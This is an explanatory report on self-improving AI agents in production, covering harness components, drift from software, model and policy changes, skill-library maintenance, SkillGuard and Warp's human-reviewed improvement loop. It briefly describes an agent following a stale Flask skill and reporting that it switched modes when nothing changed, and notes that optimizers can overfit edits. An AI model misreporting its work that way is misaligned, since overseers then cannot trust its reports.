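# Self-improving AI agents in production: why organisations maintain components proactively, and what can go wrong

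## What is a self-improving agent, and which of its parts change?

A self-improving AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that uses records of its past work to make lasting changes to how it does later work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search function or a payment system, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The model keeps nothing from one task to the next, so anything the agent learns in use must be stored either in the model's numerical parameters (its weights) or in the text and software around the model.

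The phrase also has an older and broader meaning. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, traces "recursive self-improvement" back to I. J. Good's 1965 idea of a machine that designs better machines. In AI today, the term can cover a model that rewrites its own weights or improves the systems used to train and deploy its successor. Companies that run agents in production, meaning in live use with real customers or staff, mostly leave the model as it is and change its instructions.

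### The parts of an agent

A customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model receives this message along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that identify the shop, set the tone and state what the agent may promise. Because the message concerns a refund, the software also loads the refund skill. A skill is a saved written procedure for one kind of task. This one, perhaps a page long, is to look up the order, check the delivery date, ask for a photo and issue the payment. An escalation rule sends any refund above £200, and any message that mentions an injury, to a human employee. The model also receives a tool description, a short text that explains what the payment function does and which inputs it needs. The model has no other information about the payment system, so if the description gives amounts in pounds and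 the function expects pence, a £40 refund becomes 40p.

Each of these four texts is a component, a part that someone can edit separately. The components, the agent's memory and the code that runs the agent together make up the harness. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide a harness by function into four areas: what the model sees, how the agent's steps are steered and limited, how it acts on the outside world, and how it checks its work before stopping. The support agent has nothing that checks its work. A sensible first improvement would be to add a check that the payment went through before the agent tells the customer it did. In *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, Wang (2026) lists this kind of check among the things an agent can learn without a new model.

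A component can be prose or code. NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* includes a support agent whose refund rule is a single line of Python that checks whether the order was delivered within the last 30 days. If the skill stated the same rule in a sentence, the model could misapply it. Code gives the same answer every time, even when a sensible employee would make an exception. Code or rules that block or alter certain actions are called guardrails. The escalation rule is one, and it becomes firmer if the payment software enforces the £200 limit.

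The harness strongly affects results. Shah and Kathrotia report that when the same model runs in different production harnesses, its typical failures (stopping before it has tested its work, repeating a command that has already failed) depend more on the harness's design than on the model family. The amount of text the model processes per solved task can differ tenfold between harnesses. Their evidence comes from coding, command-line and computer-use tasks, so we can only guess how large the effect is in customer support.

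### Changing the weights or changing the harness

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness. The harness, Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ), consists of prompts, memory, tools with their descriptions, and control logic. An improvement to the harness leaves the weights alone, so θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, and produces Σₜ₊₁ from earlier versions of the harness and signals from the agent's own work, such as results, critiques or suggested edits. An improvement to the weights changes θ and leaves the harness alone.

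Their definition counts only changes that outlast a single task. If the support agent quotes the wrong refund period and corrects itself two messages later, it has not improved in this sense, because the correction is lost when the conversation ends.

Changing a model's weights means training it further. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that can edit both its harness and its model. Although the method trains only a small set of added parameters, each weight update runs on data-centre processors, through a pipeline that generates attempts, assigns rewards and computes the adjustments. By contrast, rewriting the refund skill takes only a text editor. Most research systems also leave the weights unchanged, including all the comparable projects in *SIA*'s table.

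The best evidence of what companies do comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen of the 20 teams interviewed used off-the-shelf models without training the weights. Teams said that training takes substantial effort and ties them to one version of a model, so they would have to repeat the training when they upgrade. Seventeen of the 20 relied on closed models, whose weights stay with the provider.

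Apart from cost, harness edits have the advantage of being readable and easy to undo. A manager who knows the refund policy can read the refund skill and spot a mistake, which nobody can do by reading a model's billions of weights. If an edit turns out to be wrong, the previous version is a file that can be restored. Ren and colleagues likewise find that harness changes are faster and more reversible but more tied to their context, while weight changes are slower but give steadier gains across many tasks.

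Restoring an old file does not bring back money that the agent paid out under the faulty one. Some failures also come from the model itself, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest a way to tell these from failures of the harness. If the model's reasoning reaches the right answer but the run still fails, because a tool rejected the format or an earlier instruction was no longer in the model's context, the harness is at fault. If every tool call works and the model has all the information in its context but still gets the substance wrong on repeated attempts, rewording the instructions is unlikely to help. The need for fast responses can also lead teams to train their models. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, three of the four cases with strict limits on response time involved tuned models.

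Automated improvement tends to change prompts more than other parts of the harness. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve other agents and, over 105 runs, found a strong bias towards editing prompts over restructuring the program. This bias is slightly worrying because, in the case of the 40p refund, it could lead an agent to add a line to the system prompt about double-checking amounts and leave the error in the tool description.

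### Reactive and proactive maintenance

Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the refund skill. Under reactive maintenance, the agent keeps refusing refunds after day 30 until a customer complains and an employee corrects the skill. Proactive maintenance means checking and improving components on a schedule or when a warning sign appears, before anyone reports a failure. The shop might run test conversations against its current policies every week, or check the refund skill whenever the share of refund chats that end with an employee jumps.

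Software engineers have long made a similar distinction. The final draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), defines corrective maintenance as changes that fix discovered problems, and preventive maintenance as changes that fix latent faults before they occur in the live system. It also defines adaptive maintenance, which keeps software usable when its surroundings change, and perfective maintenance, which improves it. *Chapter 5* of SWEBOK, the profession's reference guide, classifies corrective and adaptive maintenance as reactive, and preventive and perfective maintenance as proactive. The guide also cites surveys in which over 80 percent of maintenance was for something other than fixing faults.

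SWEBOK's scheme doesn't fit agents perfectly. Updating the refund skill to match a 60-day policy is adaptive work, which the scheme classes as reactive even if the shop does it before any customer notices. For agents, it's more useful to ask whether the repair came before or after somebody reported a failure. Proactive work on agents also isn't always preventive in the standard's strict sense, because a weekly check may well find a fault that has already spoiled forty conversations without anyone complaining.

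Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes guidance for companies that operate agents. Its *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* describes five levels of maturity, which the table below applies to the shop's policy change.

| Level | What AWS describes | What happens to the refund skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Prompts sit in application code or in hand-kept copies. Changes go live untested, with no version history. | It stays wrong until customers complain, and a bad repair leaves no earlier version to restore. |
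| 2. Emerging | Prompts live in a versioned store. Colleagues review changes. Rollback is possible but manual. | A complaint still starts the repair, but a second person reads the new wording. |
| 3. Defined | Every prompt passes through draft, review, active and archived stages, with automated evaluation before release. | The new wording has to pass a set of test conversations before customers meet it. |
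| 4. Proactive | Changes roll out in stages. Feedback from several channels feeds a list of improvements. | A rise in escalated refund chats puts the skill on the list, and the new version starts with a small share of customers. |
| 5. Optimized | Rollback is automatic within minutes. Teams can trace each change in quality to a version. | If the new wording makes things worse, the platform withdraws it almost at once. |

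At the lowest level, maintenance is purely reactive. Levels 2 and 3 mostly make repairs safer, and a company could reach level 3 while still waiting for complaints. Level 4 is the first at which signals from ordinary use feed a standing list of improvements. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* lists such signals: ratings, abandoned tasks, escalations, repeated attempts, and business figures such as resolution time. Severe cases go straight to a person, and the rest wait for a batch review. The same guidance recommends comparing results before and after each fix, which AWS says is the step teams skip most often. AWS's *Focus area 5* has an example similar to the shop's, in which monitoring reveals a jump in a customer-support agent's costs and the team retunes the agent's prompts without a customer having to complain first.

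This scale comes from a vendor, AWS, and its descriptions name AWS products from level 2 upwards. It helps show what the practices look like, but it has no data on how many companies are at each level. AWS also uses "configuration drift" to mean that a live setting differs from its approved version. In the wider sense, drift is a growing mismatch between a component and the tools, data, models or policies it was written for, and it can affect a component that still matches its approved version exactly.

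### Reporting, proposing and applying

The AWS levels don't specify who writes the new wording. Ursekar and colleagues describe the usual manual routine, in which someone changes something, runs the tests, reads the records, adjusts and repeats. They expect this to become a bottleneck as companies run more agents.

An improvement loop automates much of that routine. It collects traces, the full records of the agent's runs, and looks for recurring failures. A model or program called the optimizer then drafts an edit to a component, such as a corrected refund period in the refund skill. The edit goes into use only if it passes an acceptance gate, which may be a set of tests, a person's approval or both. Then the loop starts again with new traces.

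Loops differ in how much they do without a person. The least autonomous only report problems. For example, a nightly job finds that the support agent is refusing refunds it should grant, and opens a ticket. A more autonomous loop also proposes a change, attaching a rewritten refund skill and its test results to the ticket, and an employee decides whether to apply it. The most autonomous loops apply the change themselves, so the new skill is live before anyone at the shop has read it.

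Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a group of agents that ran a simulated amusement park. After each run, the surrounding software evaluated the results and rewrote the agents' strategy documents. The score rose from 12,121 in the first run to 483,019 in the seventh, with fixed weights and no human intervention between runs. The improvement is impressive, but it comes from a single series of runs in a game with an exact score and no real customers. IBM's *ALTK Evolve* is aimed at more ordinary work. It searches traces for general rules, keeps those that score well on frequency, impact and confidence, and gives the agent the relevant ones when it begins a new task.

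Systems that apply their own changes differ in whether they test them first, and AWS treats this difference as decisive. The principle in its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* is "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime", because feedback from live use is noisy and a bad automatic update reaches every running copy of the agent. Under this principle, a loop could release the new refund skill without a person's approval if it tested the skill offline first and introduced it gradually.

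Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as self-improvement. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses the "locus of autonomy" as the test and contrasts self-evolving agents with pipelines in which engineers choose the data and schedule the updates. A loop that requires an employee's approval would probably fail that test. Ren and colleagues' definition depends more on whether the signal for the change came from the agent's own work, and such a loop arguably meets it.

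Most of what companies call self-improvement in production appears to be the proposing kind, in which software drafts changes and a person decides whether to adopt them. There doesn't seem to be a direct count, and the nearest figures are again from Pan and colleagues. Among 53 deployed agents, 34% had prompts written entirely by hand, 45% had prompts that people drafted with a language model's help, and 9% used an automatic prompt optimizer. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimization. Among teams that described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output. One team's agent recommends fixes to live computer systems, and engineers carry them out. A team that cautious would be unlikely to let the same agent rewrite its own instructions without review.

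These numbers are better evidence that self-applied changes were rare than that proposing loops were common, because a person who asks a model to polish a prompt is not running a loop. Pan and colleagues reached respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they caution against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The numbers date from April to November 2025, and the share of self-applied changes may well have grown since.

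## Why do components stop working when nobody has changed them?

A component can fail without being edited because it depends on things outside itself. The shop's refund skill depends on the payment function, how the model reads instructions, the refund policy and the other skills in the library. If any of these changes, the skill can become wrong even though its text stays the same. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, similarly attributes stale skill libraries to drift in tasks, tools, models and safety constraints. Many of these failures produce no error message, so a company that waits for errors finds them late or not at all.

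### The software changes

Flask, a Python framework for building websites, had a setting called FLASK_ENV that put an application into development or production mode, until version 2.3.0 removed it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for the earlier version 2.2.5 that still uses the setting in its instructions, reference table and script.

Whether an agent that follows this skill sees an error depends on which line it runs. A script line that reads the mode from the application should crash, because Flask no longer has that property. But a line that sets FLASK_ENV runs normally, since a program can create an environment variable with any name, and Flask ignores it. The agent could then report that it has switched the site to development mode when the mode hasn't changed.

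Duan and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents can keep such skills up to date. It covers 105 releases of 57 open-source projects, most of them AI and machine-learning software. For each release, two models wrote skills from the old version of the code, and an expert picked the better set and corrected it. The researchers then compared the skills with the official record of code changes (the patch) and marked every line that the release had made wrong. The median release invalidated 92 lines of its skill set.

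The agent under test receives the old skills and the patch, and has 50 turns to update the skills. Let G be the set of stale lines and R the set of old lines that the agent deletes or rewrites. Then

- recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|, the share of stale lines that the agent dealt with,
- precision = |G ∩ R| / |R|, the share of its changes that hit a stale line,
- F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|), which combines the two.

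Average F₁, which penalises both missed stale lines and unnecessary changes, ranged from 29.9% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 caught the most stale lines (74.6%), but it changed on average 2.84 times as many lines as were stale, and its precision was only 55.7%. MiniMax-M2.5 left more than three quarters of the stale lines in place. Part of the difficulty is finding the right files. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files were affected raised average F₁ from 32.8% to only 45.0%.

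The test was easier because the agents knew that a release had happened and had the full list of changes. It was also harsh in some ways, since it used releases chosen for having made skills stale and its metric penalises harmless rewording. Because of how the releases were chosen, we can't use the results to estimate how often releases make skills stale. The test also didn't measure how much damage the remaining stale lines would do. The six models are no longer the newest, and current ones would probably score higher.

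In a smaller experiment on ten of the projects, up-to-date skills raised GPT-5.4's average score from 5.88 to 8.68 out of 10. The gain was largest on projects where the model did worst without help, which are presumably also those where it is least able to detect an outdated instruction.

### The model is replaced

Companies that rely on closed models can't keep an old one for as long as they like. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account of migration in commercial products, estimates that providers retire models, and companies have to replace them, roughly every 12 months.

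Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the model down. Human annotators classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to live applications and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage.

A request to a retired model returns an error, so this should be the easiest kind of drift to notice, but in 8% of the genuine migrations the application's own error handling had hidden the failure. One application for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

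Switching to a new model stops the errors, but the old prompts may not work as they did before. *AI Assurance* (2026) explains that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly, apply safety constraints more aggressively or read ambiguous wording differently. Suppose the refund skill tells the agent to ask for a photo of the damage. The old model skipped this step if the customer had already sent one, but a more literal model asks again. Only 8% of the commits (saved code changes) that Kim matched to a retirement modified prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

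Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how results change when only the model changes. They ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with otherwise identical requests. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. A company that looked only at the average would have approved the upgrade and missed these declines.

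The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the same score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored surface formatting. A human reader might not care about such differences, but a payment function that expects "40" might reject "£40". These were benchmark questions rather than production prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to a company's own agents, but the reason for testing individual cases still applies.

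Grading prompts have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested prompts that models use to judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Regressions appeared in all six model families, and in nearly all of them a prompt with a detailed rubric regressed more than a simpler one. Replacing the judge's model in an improvement loop could therefore change the scores even when the agent's work is no better or worse.

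Model providers advise against reusing prompts unchanged on a new model. OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start with a fresh, minimal prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends re-checking any technique measured on one model before using it on another.

A better model can also make a component unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process. Engineers added resets to the harness, each of which gave the agent a clean start with a handover note. The behaviour disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, according to a summary of a conference talk on the case by AI Engineer (2026). The resets then served no purpose, and Anthropic acknowledges that they add complexity, text to process and delay to each run.

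Leftover instructions of this kind can make up a large share of a prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old instructions still worked, so no error message would have prompted the clean-up.

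### The policy changes

When the shop moves to its 60-day refund period, the agent's skill still states the old, shorter one. The payment function works, but the agent follows the skill and wrongly refuses a refund on day 45. Every step in the trace succeeds, so a monitor that checks for technical faults finds none. The customer may not complain either, since the refusal looks like company policy.

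Little evidence has been published on this cause, perhaps because software releases leave public records and changes of company policy mostly don't. The closest account is *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation* by Mahesh (2026), a reliability engineer at Google. It describes how teams in a growing organisation copy shared instructions, including safety policies and escalation rules, into the prompts of many agents. The copies then diverge. If the shop's chat, email and phone agents each have their own copy of the refund period and an employee updates only two of them, the shop has two refund policies.

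Correcting a long prompt is also risky, because a reviewer can't see which parts of the agent a change will affect, as they can with a function in ordinary code. Mahesh warns that one added sentence can affect the whole agent, improving one workflow while breaking another without anyone noticing. For example, a line that encourages the agent to be flexible about late refunds could also make it more willing to pay claims it should refer to an employee. A mistake such as a missing variable can stay hidden even longer, because the prompt may fail only when a customer triggers a rarely used workflow.

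Mahesh's remedy is to write each shared policy once, in its own file, and have software insert it into every agent's prompt. The software stops the release if a file or variable is missing, and checks that the prompt in use matches its source files. This should prevent inconsistent copies, but it wouldn't help if the single copy still gave the refund period as 30 days, because the prompt and its source would match. Mahesh gives no figures on how often any of these problems occur.

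### The library grows

An agent usually starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and loads a skill's full text when its description seems relevant. As a result, adding one skill can affect the others. Suppose the shop adds a warranty skill and describes it as handling faulty products. The customer with the broken kettle might now get the warranty procedure instead of a refund, or the agent might load both skills and find two different deadlines.

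*Skill-Use* (2026) and *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) point to different selection errors. *Skill-Use* tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with one skill right for the task and the rest random. Performance dropped visibly at ten skills, especially for weaker models. In most failures with the larger libraries, the agent loaded no skill. Wrong choices were rare and mainly involved skills with broad, overlapping descriptions, such as those for test-driven development and software architecture.

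*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested the effect of adding similar skills. With 20 distinct skills, selection was always correct. Adding one close competitor for each skill reduced accuracy by 7–30%, and adding two reduced it by 17–63%. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents.

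The two results are compatible because random skills rarely resemble each other. Company libraries probably have more overlap than random ones. *SkillCoach* (2026) describes how teams accumulate skills for reporting, data cleaning and compliance checks, and how these skills share trigger words and parts of their procedures. If company libraries do overlap more, a small library with several near-duplicates may cause more trouble than a large one whose skills are clearly distinct.

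Selection errors are also hard to notice. An agent that doesn't load the refund skill can still write a fluent answer based on what shops generally do, and the trace will contain no failed step.

### Finding a broken assumption before it causes a failure

A common way to repair a skill is to wait for a run to fail and give the error to a model. This can't work for an ignored setting, an old refund period or a skill that never loads, because none of these produces an error. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) adds that a person who reads outdated instructions can often spot the problem and work around it, whereas an agent may carry them out.

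The obvious alternative is to monitor everything a skill mentions and raise an alarm when any of it changes, but many such changes don't matter. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, designed a system called SkillGuard to separate the ones that do. Suppose the refund skill sends payments to version 1 of a payment company's interface, and a note at the bottom links to a tutorial on version 1. If the company retires version 1 and takes down the tutorial, only the first change breaks the skill. SkillGuard would handle the case in four steps:

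1. It collects the skill's references to the outside world. Fixed text patterns pick out web addresses, version numbers, software packages and settings. A language model adds assumptions that appear only in the prose, such as the expected format of a reply.
2. The model labels each reference as operational if the skill needs it in order to work, and as incidental if not. The payment address is operational and the tutorial link is incidental. Each record, which the researchers call a contract, contains the type of assumption, its role, its value and the passage it came from. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.
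3. SkillGuard checks the operational records only. If it has a list of known changes, it compares each value in the skill with the old values on the list. Otherwise it consults live sources, such as package registries and the web addresses themselves.
4. When an assumption no longer holds, a model receives the skill, the broken record and the new value if there is one. It writes two candidate repairs, and SkillGuard accepts the first that passes a check. For simple substitutions, the new value must be present and the old one gone.

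Labelling the references before checking them keeps false alarms down. Probes that checked every value without this step had a false-positive rate of 40%.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with five language models on known changes. Every alarm was correct with all five, but the share of broken skills it caught ranged from 24% to 76%, depending on the model. It also raised no false alarms in 599 control cases, although 349 of these were easier cases in which the skill was unchanged or merely reformatted. The other 250 were harder because values had really changed, but without affecting how the skill worked. Zero false alarms in 250 cases is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

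A live test on 49 real skills is more informative. The researchers recorded in advance that 22 of the skills had drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, and missed the other 10. The remaining two flags counted as false alarms, a rate of 7% among the 27 sound skills, although a later review judged both to be genuine drift. A team could trust most of these alarms, but it couldn't assume that an unflagged skill was sound.

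For repairs, the researchers varied how much the model knew about the problem:

| Information or method | Rounds | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that the skill is stale | 1 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Plain description of the change | 1 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| SkillGuard's broken record | 1 | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Self-refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work | 3 | 16 of 20 (80%) |
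| Full specification of the change | 3 | 25 of 32 (78%) |

Knowing what has changed clearly helps, but it's much less clear that SkillGuard's format is better than a plain sentence, because the difference between 78% and 60% is not statistically significant in samples this small. SkillGuard needed less text than Self-refine for a similar result, about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per skill compared with 18,000 for Self-refine.

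The success rates also depend on a literal check for the exact new value, which can reject a valid repair that doesn't use that value and accept a skill that contains it but still doesn't work. Changes to how a program logs in were especially hard to repair because they often require a new procedure rather than just a new value. In one breakdown of the results, SkillGuard repaired none of the three. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, it detected 8 of 11 drifted skills and repaired 3 of those, or 27% of the total. Fan and colleagues recommend that people review repairs before using them in production, which seems right given these numbers.

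SkillGuard mainly addresses changes in software, where a program can check a skill against a registry or a web address. The shop's refund policy has no public registry, so to catch policy changes automatically, the shop would need an authoritative copy of the policy that a program could compare with the skill. Detecting problems caused by a change of model or a crowded library requires test runs instead, because each skill may look correct when a program reads it alone.

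### How much maintenance do skills get?

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 84,200 skills and 750,898 related commits from public GitHub projects. After they were created, 58.5% of the skills were changed fewer than five times, and only 4% were changed more than 20 times. The frequently changed skills were mostly packages with extra documents, scripts or project-specific resources.

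The changes also came in bursts. The next change to a skill followed within a week in 83.1% of cases and took more than a month in only 6%. Huang and colleagues think developers adjust a skill quickly in response to early use, then leave it once it seems stable. That would be a reasonable way to finish a new skill, but it does little to keep the skill working after a software release six months later.

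Skills probably get even less maintenance than the 58.5% figure suggests, because the study included only skills with more than three commits. But the data run only from September 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, so many of these skills were too new to need much maintenance.

The content of the skills makes silent failure more likely. Only 35.2% included steps for verifying results, and 49.6% said what to do when something fails. Also, 28.9% did not say when an agent should use them, which may contribute to the selection errors in larger libraries.

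Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects. About 53% of these copies never changed after adoption, and 40.2% of those missed later updates to the original, which is the copy-paste drift that Mahesh describes. When developers maintained their own skills, they added material about six times as often as they removed it, so even active maintenance tends to make skills longer.

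Neither GitHub study tested whether the unchanged skills still worked, and a skill that nobody has edited for months may be sound. The live test of SkillGuard is a rough sign that many unedited skills are not, since 22 of the 49 skills it tested had drifted in at least one place. But the sample is small and consists of software-development skills, so the share could be quite different among customer-service skills like the shop's.

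## How does an improvement loop work in a running organisation?

Components can fail without producing an error message, so an improvement loop has to search the agent's past work for unreported failures and work out which component caused each one. How organisations do this depends mostly on what evidence they have that a piece of work was good or bad.

### The four stages and their objective

Shah and Kathrotia divide the loop into four stages. In the shop, they could go like this:

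1. Diagnose. Among the traces, the loop finds thirty chats in which the agent refused a refund between day 31 and day 60.
2. Propose. The optimizer drafts an edit that changes the period in the refund skill to 60 days.
3. Validate. The agent works through test chats with the edited skill, including some that the old version handled correctly. These could show, for example, that the new wording has made the agent stop asking for photos.
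4. Deploy. The edit becomes the default. Some systems instead keep several versions of the harness, and a small program called a router picks one for each request.

Thirty chats are much better evidence than one, because agents also make random slips, such as a mistyped search. An optimizer can't distinguish a slip from a fault in the harness from a single failed run, so it may add a rule against an error that would never have happened again. Shah and Kathrotia describe several ways to find the faults. The loop can group failures by error message, compare a passing and a failing run of the same task, or trace the final error back to the earliest step that caused it. It can also ask the agent where its tools or instructions hindered it, and keep only the complaints that the trace supports.

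Writing the edit seems to be the easier part. In experiments that Shah and Kathrotia cite, models above a certain competence level proposed edits about as good as those of the strongest models, because diagnosing a batch of traces is simpler than doing the whole task.

The aim of the loop, in slightly simplified notation, is to

maximise E[Rₓ(τ)] over all h in H, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1.

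- h is a harness, and H is the set of harnesses that the optimizer could produce. The model's weights stay fixed.
- x is a task, and τ (tau) is the trace of one run on that task.
- Rₓ(τ) is 1 if a verifier accepts the run and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier is a check that the agent can't alter, such as a set of hidden tests for a piece of code.
- C(τ) is the number of tokens that the run uses, and B is the budget for an average run.
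- E is the average over tasks and runs, so E[Rₓ(τ)] is the success rate.
- h₀ is the starting harness, and G(h, h₀) is the acceptance gate. It equals 1 if the changed code actually runs and the new harness does no worse than h₀ on a validation set, which is a held-out set of tasks. Otherwise it equals 0.

Suppose the shop's agent settles 90% of refund chats correctly and uses 8,000 tokens per chat, with a budget of 10,000. An edit that raises success to 94% but uses 12,000 tokens is over budget. An edit that reaches 93% with 9,000 tokens is acceptable if it does at least as well as the old skill on the validation chats. This validation gate is needed because an optimizer can easily fit its edits to the few tasks it has seen. In a small coding experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, the gate rejected an edit that raised the score on the development tasks but lowered it on the validation tasks.

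The formula doesn't specify whether "no worse" refers to the average or to each task. Xu and Wu found that a better average can hide many regressions, so a cautious team would check individual tasks too.

Rₓ is the hardest part to supply in practice. A programmer can write tests for code, but no simple test can show that a support conversation went well or that an agent worked sensibly. Organisations therefore use substitutes, and the loop's quality depends heavily on how good these are.

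### Warp's loop for coding agents

Warp, a company that makes software for programmers, uses a language model as the substitute. Its "software factory" is a group of agents that sort incoming requests, write specifications, change code and review the changes. Kodithala recalls in *The missing feedback loop for software factories* that employees used to post complaints about the agents in a chat channel, and colleagues then tried to fix the skills and prompts. Warp found this reactive maintenance too crude and built a loop that begins with scorers.

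A scorer is a judge with written criteria for one aspect of the work, such as efficiency or code quality. The team chooses which agents it grades and gives it labels, each with a value between 0 and 1. In Kodithala's example, the scorer can label a run as clean (1.0), as containing unnecessary comments (0.7) or as introducing needless complexity (0.3). The team also sets a pass threshold, and if it is 0.8, only clean runs pass.

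Scoring costs money, because another agent has to read the whole transcript of each run, and by default Warp scores only 25% of runs. This is enough to find recurring faults. If runs are sampled at random, a fault that appears in ten runs has only about a 6% chance of being missed every time (0.75¹⁰). A fault that appears once has a 75% chance of being missed, so guardrails, rather than sampling, have to stop rare but serious mistakes such as a single refund of £4,000.

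Every few hours, a scheduled job checks for unprocessed failures. If there are any, it passes them as a batch to a self-improvement agent, the optimizer in this loop. The agent searches the transcripts for causes and drafts changes to the skills or configuration. It presents the changes as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text, together with the failed runs, the evidence and the expected effect. A person then reviews the diff, and according to Warp no proposal takes effect on its own.

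#### The 275 actions

One of these changes began with a one-line fix to a web page's styling. An agent used 275 computer actions to check the fix, repeatedly taking screenshots and zooming in. The fix may well have been correct, so a test of the result alone could have passed the run. In the formula, the problem was the cost C(τ) rather than the success Rₓ(τ).

The efficiency scorer caught the problem. Warp sets this scorer's threshold at 1.0, so any run below the top label fails. The resulting edit requires agents to use the page's structure and computed styles to decide what to screenshot. The browser records each element's exact position, size, colour and spacing, so an agent can check most of a styling fix from that record and then take one screenshot of the right spot.

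This repair seems sensible, and it addresses the cause better than a limit on the number of screenshots would. But Kodithala gives no figures for efficiency before and after the edit, and describes only one such run, so it is hard to know whether the problem was recurring or a one-off.

The loop also found silent faults. Some instructions referred to skills that were missing from the agent's environment, and nobody at Warp had noticed. Warp merged more than ten of the loop's proposals within a few days.

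#### Redrafting instead of adding

A language model correcting a skill tends to add a paragraph at the end. Kodithala calls this the most common failure that Warp guards against. The self-improvement agent has to consider the skill as a whole, redraft it and remove outdated guidance.

Suppose the shop's refund skill gives a period of 30 days in its second paragraph. A loop that only adds text would append a note that the period is now 60 days, and perhaps later another about sale items. The agent would then have to work out which of the three statements applies. A redraft instead replaces "30" with "60" in the original sentence. Redrafting also keeps skills from growing with every edit, which Gao and colleagues found happens when human developers maintain them.

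A redraft is harder to review than an added paragraph, though, because it may drop a line that still mattered, such as the instruction to refer injuries to an employee. The reviewer has to check the deletions as well as the new text.

Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* adds that a skill should state principles rather than rules, because rules break in situations that their writer didn't foresee. Its example of a principle is to confirm that a bug report contains enough information for a newcomer to reproduce the problem. This is good advice for work that needs judgement, but less so for a refund limit, where the shop wants the same answer every time. Some of Warp's own merged changes are rules. For example, one requires agents that employees start from the chat program to report at intervals that they are still working. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that step-by-step instructions make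 agents rigid and that short prohibitions work better. This only partly supports Warp's advice, because prohibitions are also rules.

#### Corrections from people

Warp also runs a version of the loop that learns from human corrections instead of a judge's scores. Lloyd's *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming requests. The agent labels a request as ready to implement, but a person changes the label to "needs info" and comments that it's unclear whether the new feature should have a setting. An improver agent that runs daily finds the correction and proposes a change to the sorting skill.

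The comment matters more than the new label because it explains why the old label was wrong. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) reports Warp's view that a few detailed comments from a senior engineer can be more useful than many quick ratings. People also give wrong feedback, so Warp advises teams to filter whose comments count and to give the improver enough context to question them. In Warp's guide, the improver may edit only a companion skill for one project, not the shared skill, which limits the damage from a bad lesson.

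#### What Warp tests

Validation is the weakest of the four stages in Warp's standard loop. Warp automatically checks every proposed change to a factory's configuration, and the factory keeps its last valid version if the new one is invalid. The check can catch a malformed file, but it doesn't test whether a new instruction makes the agent work better.

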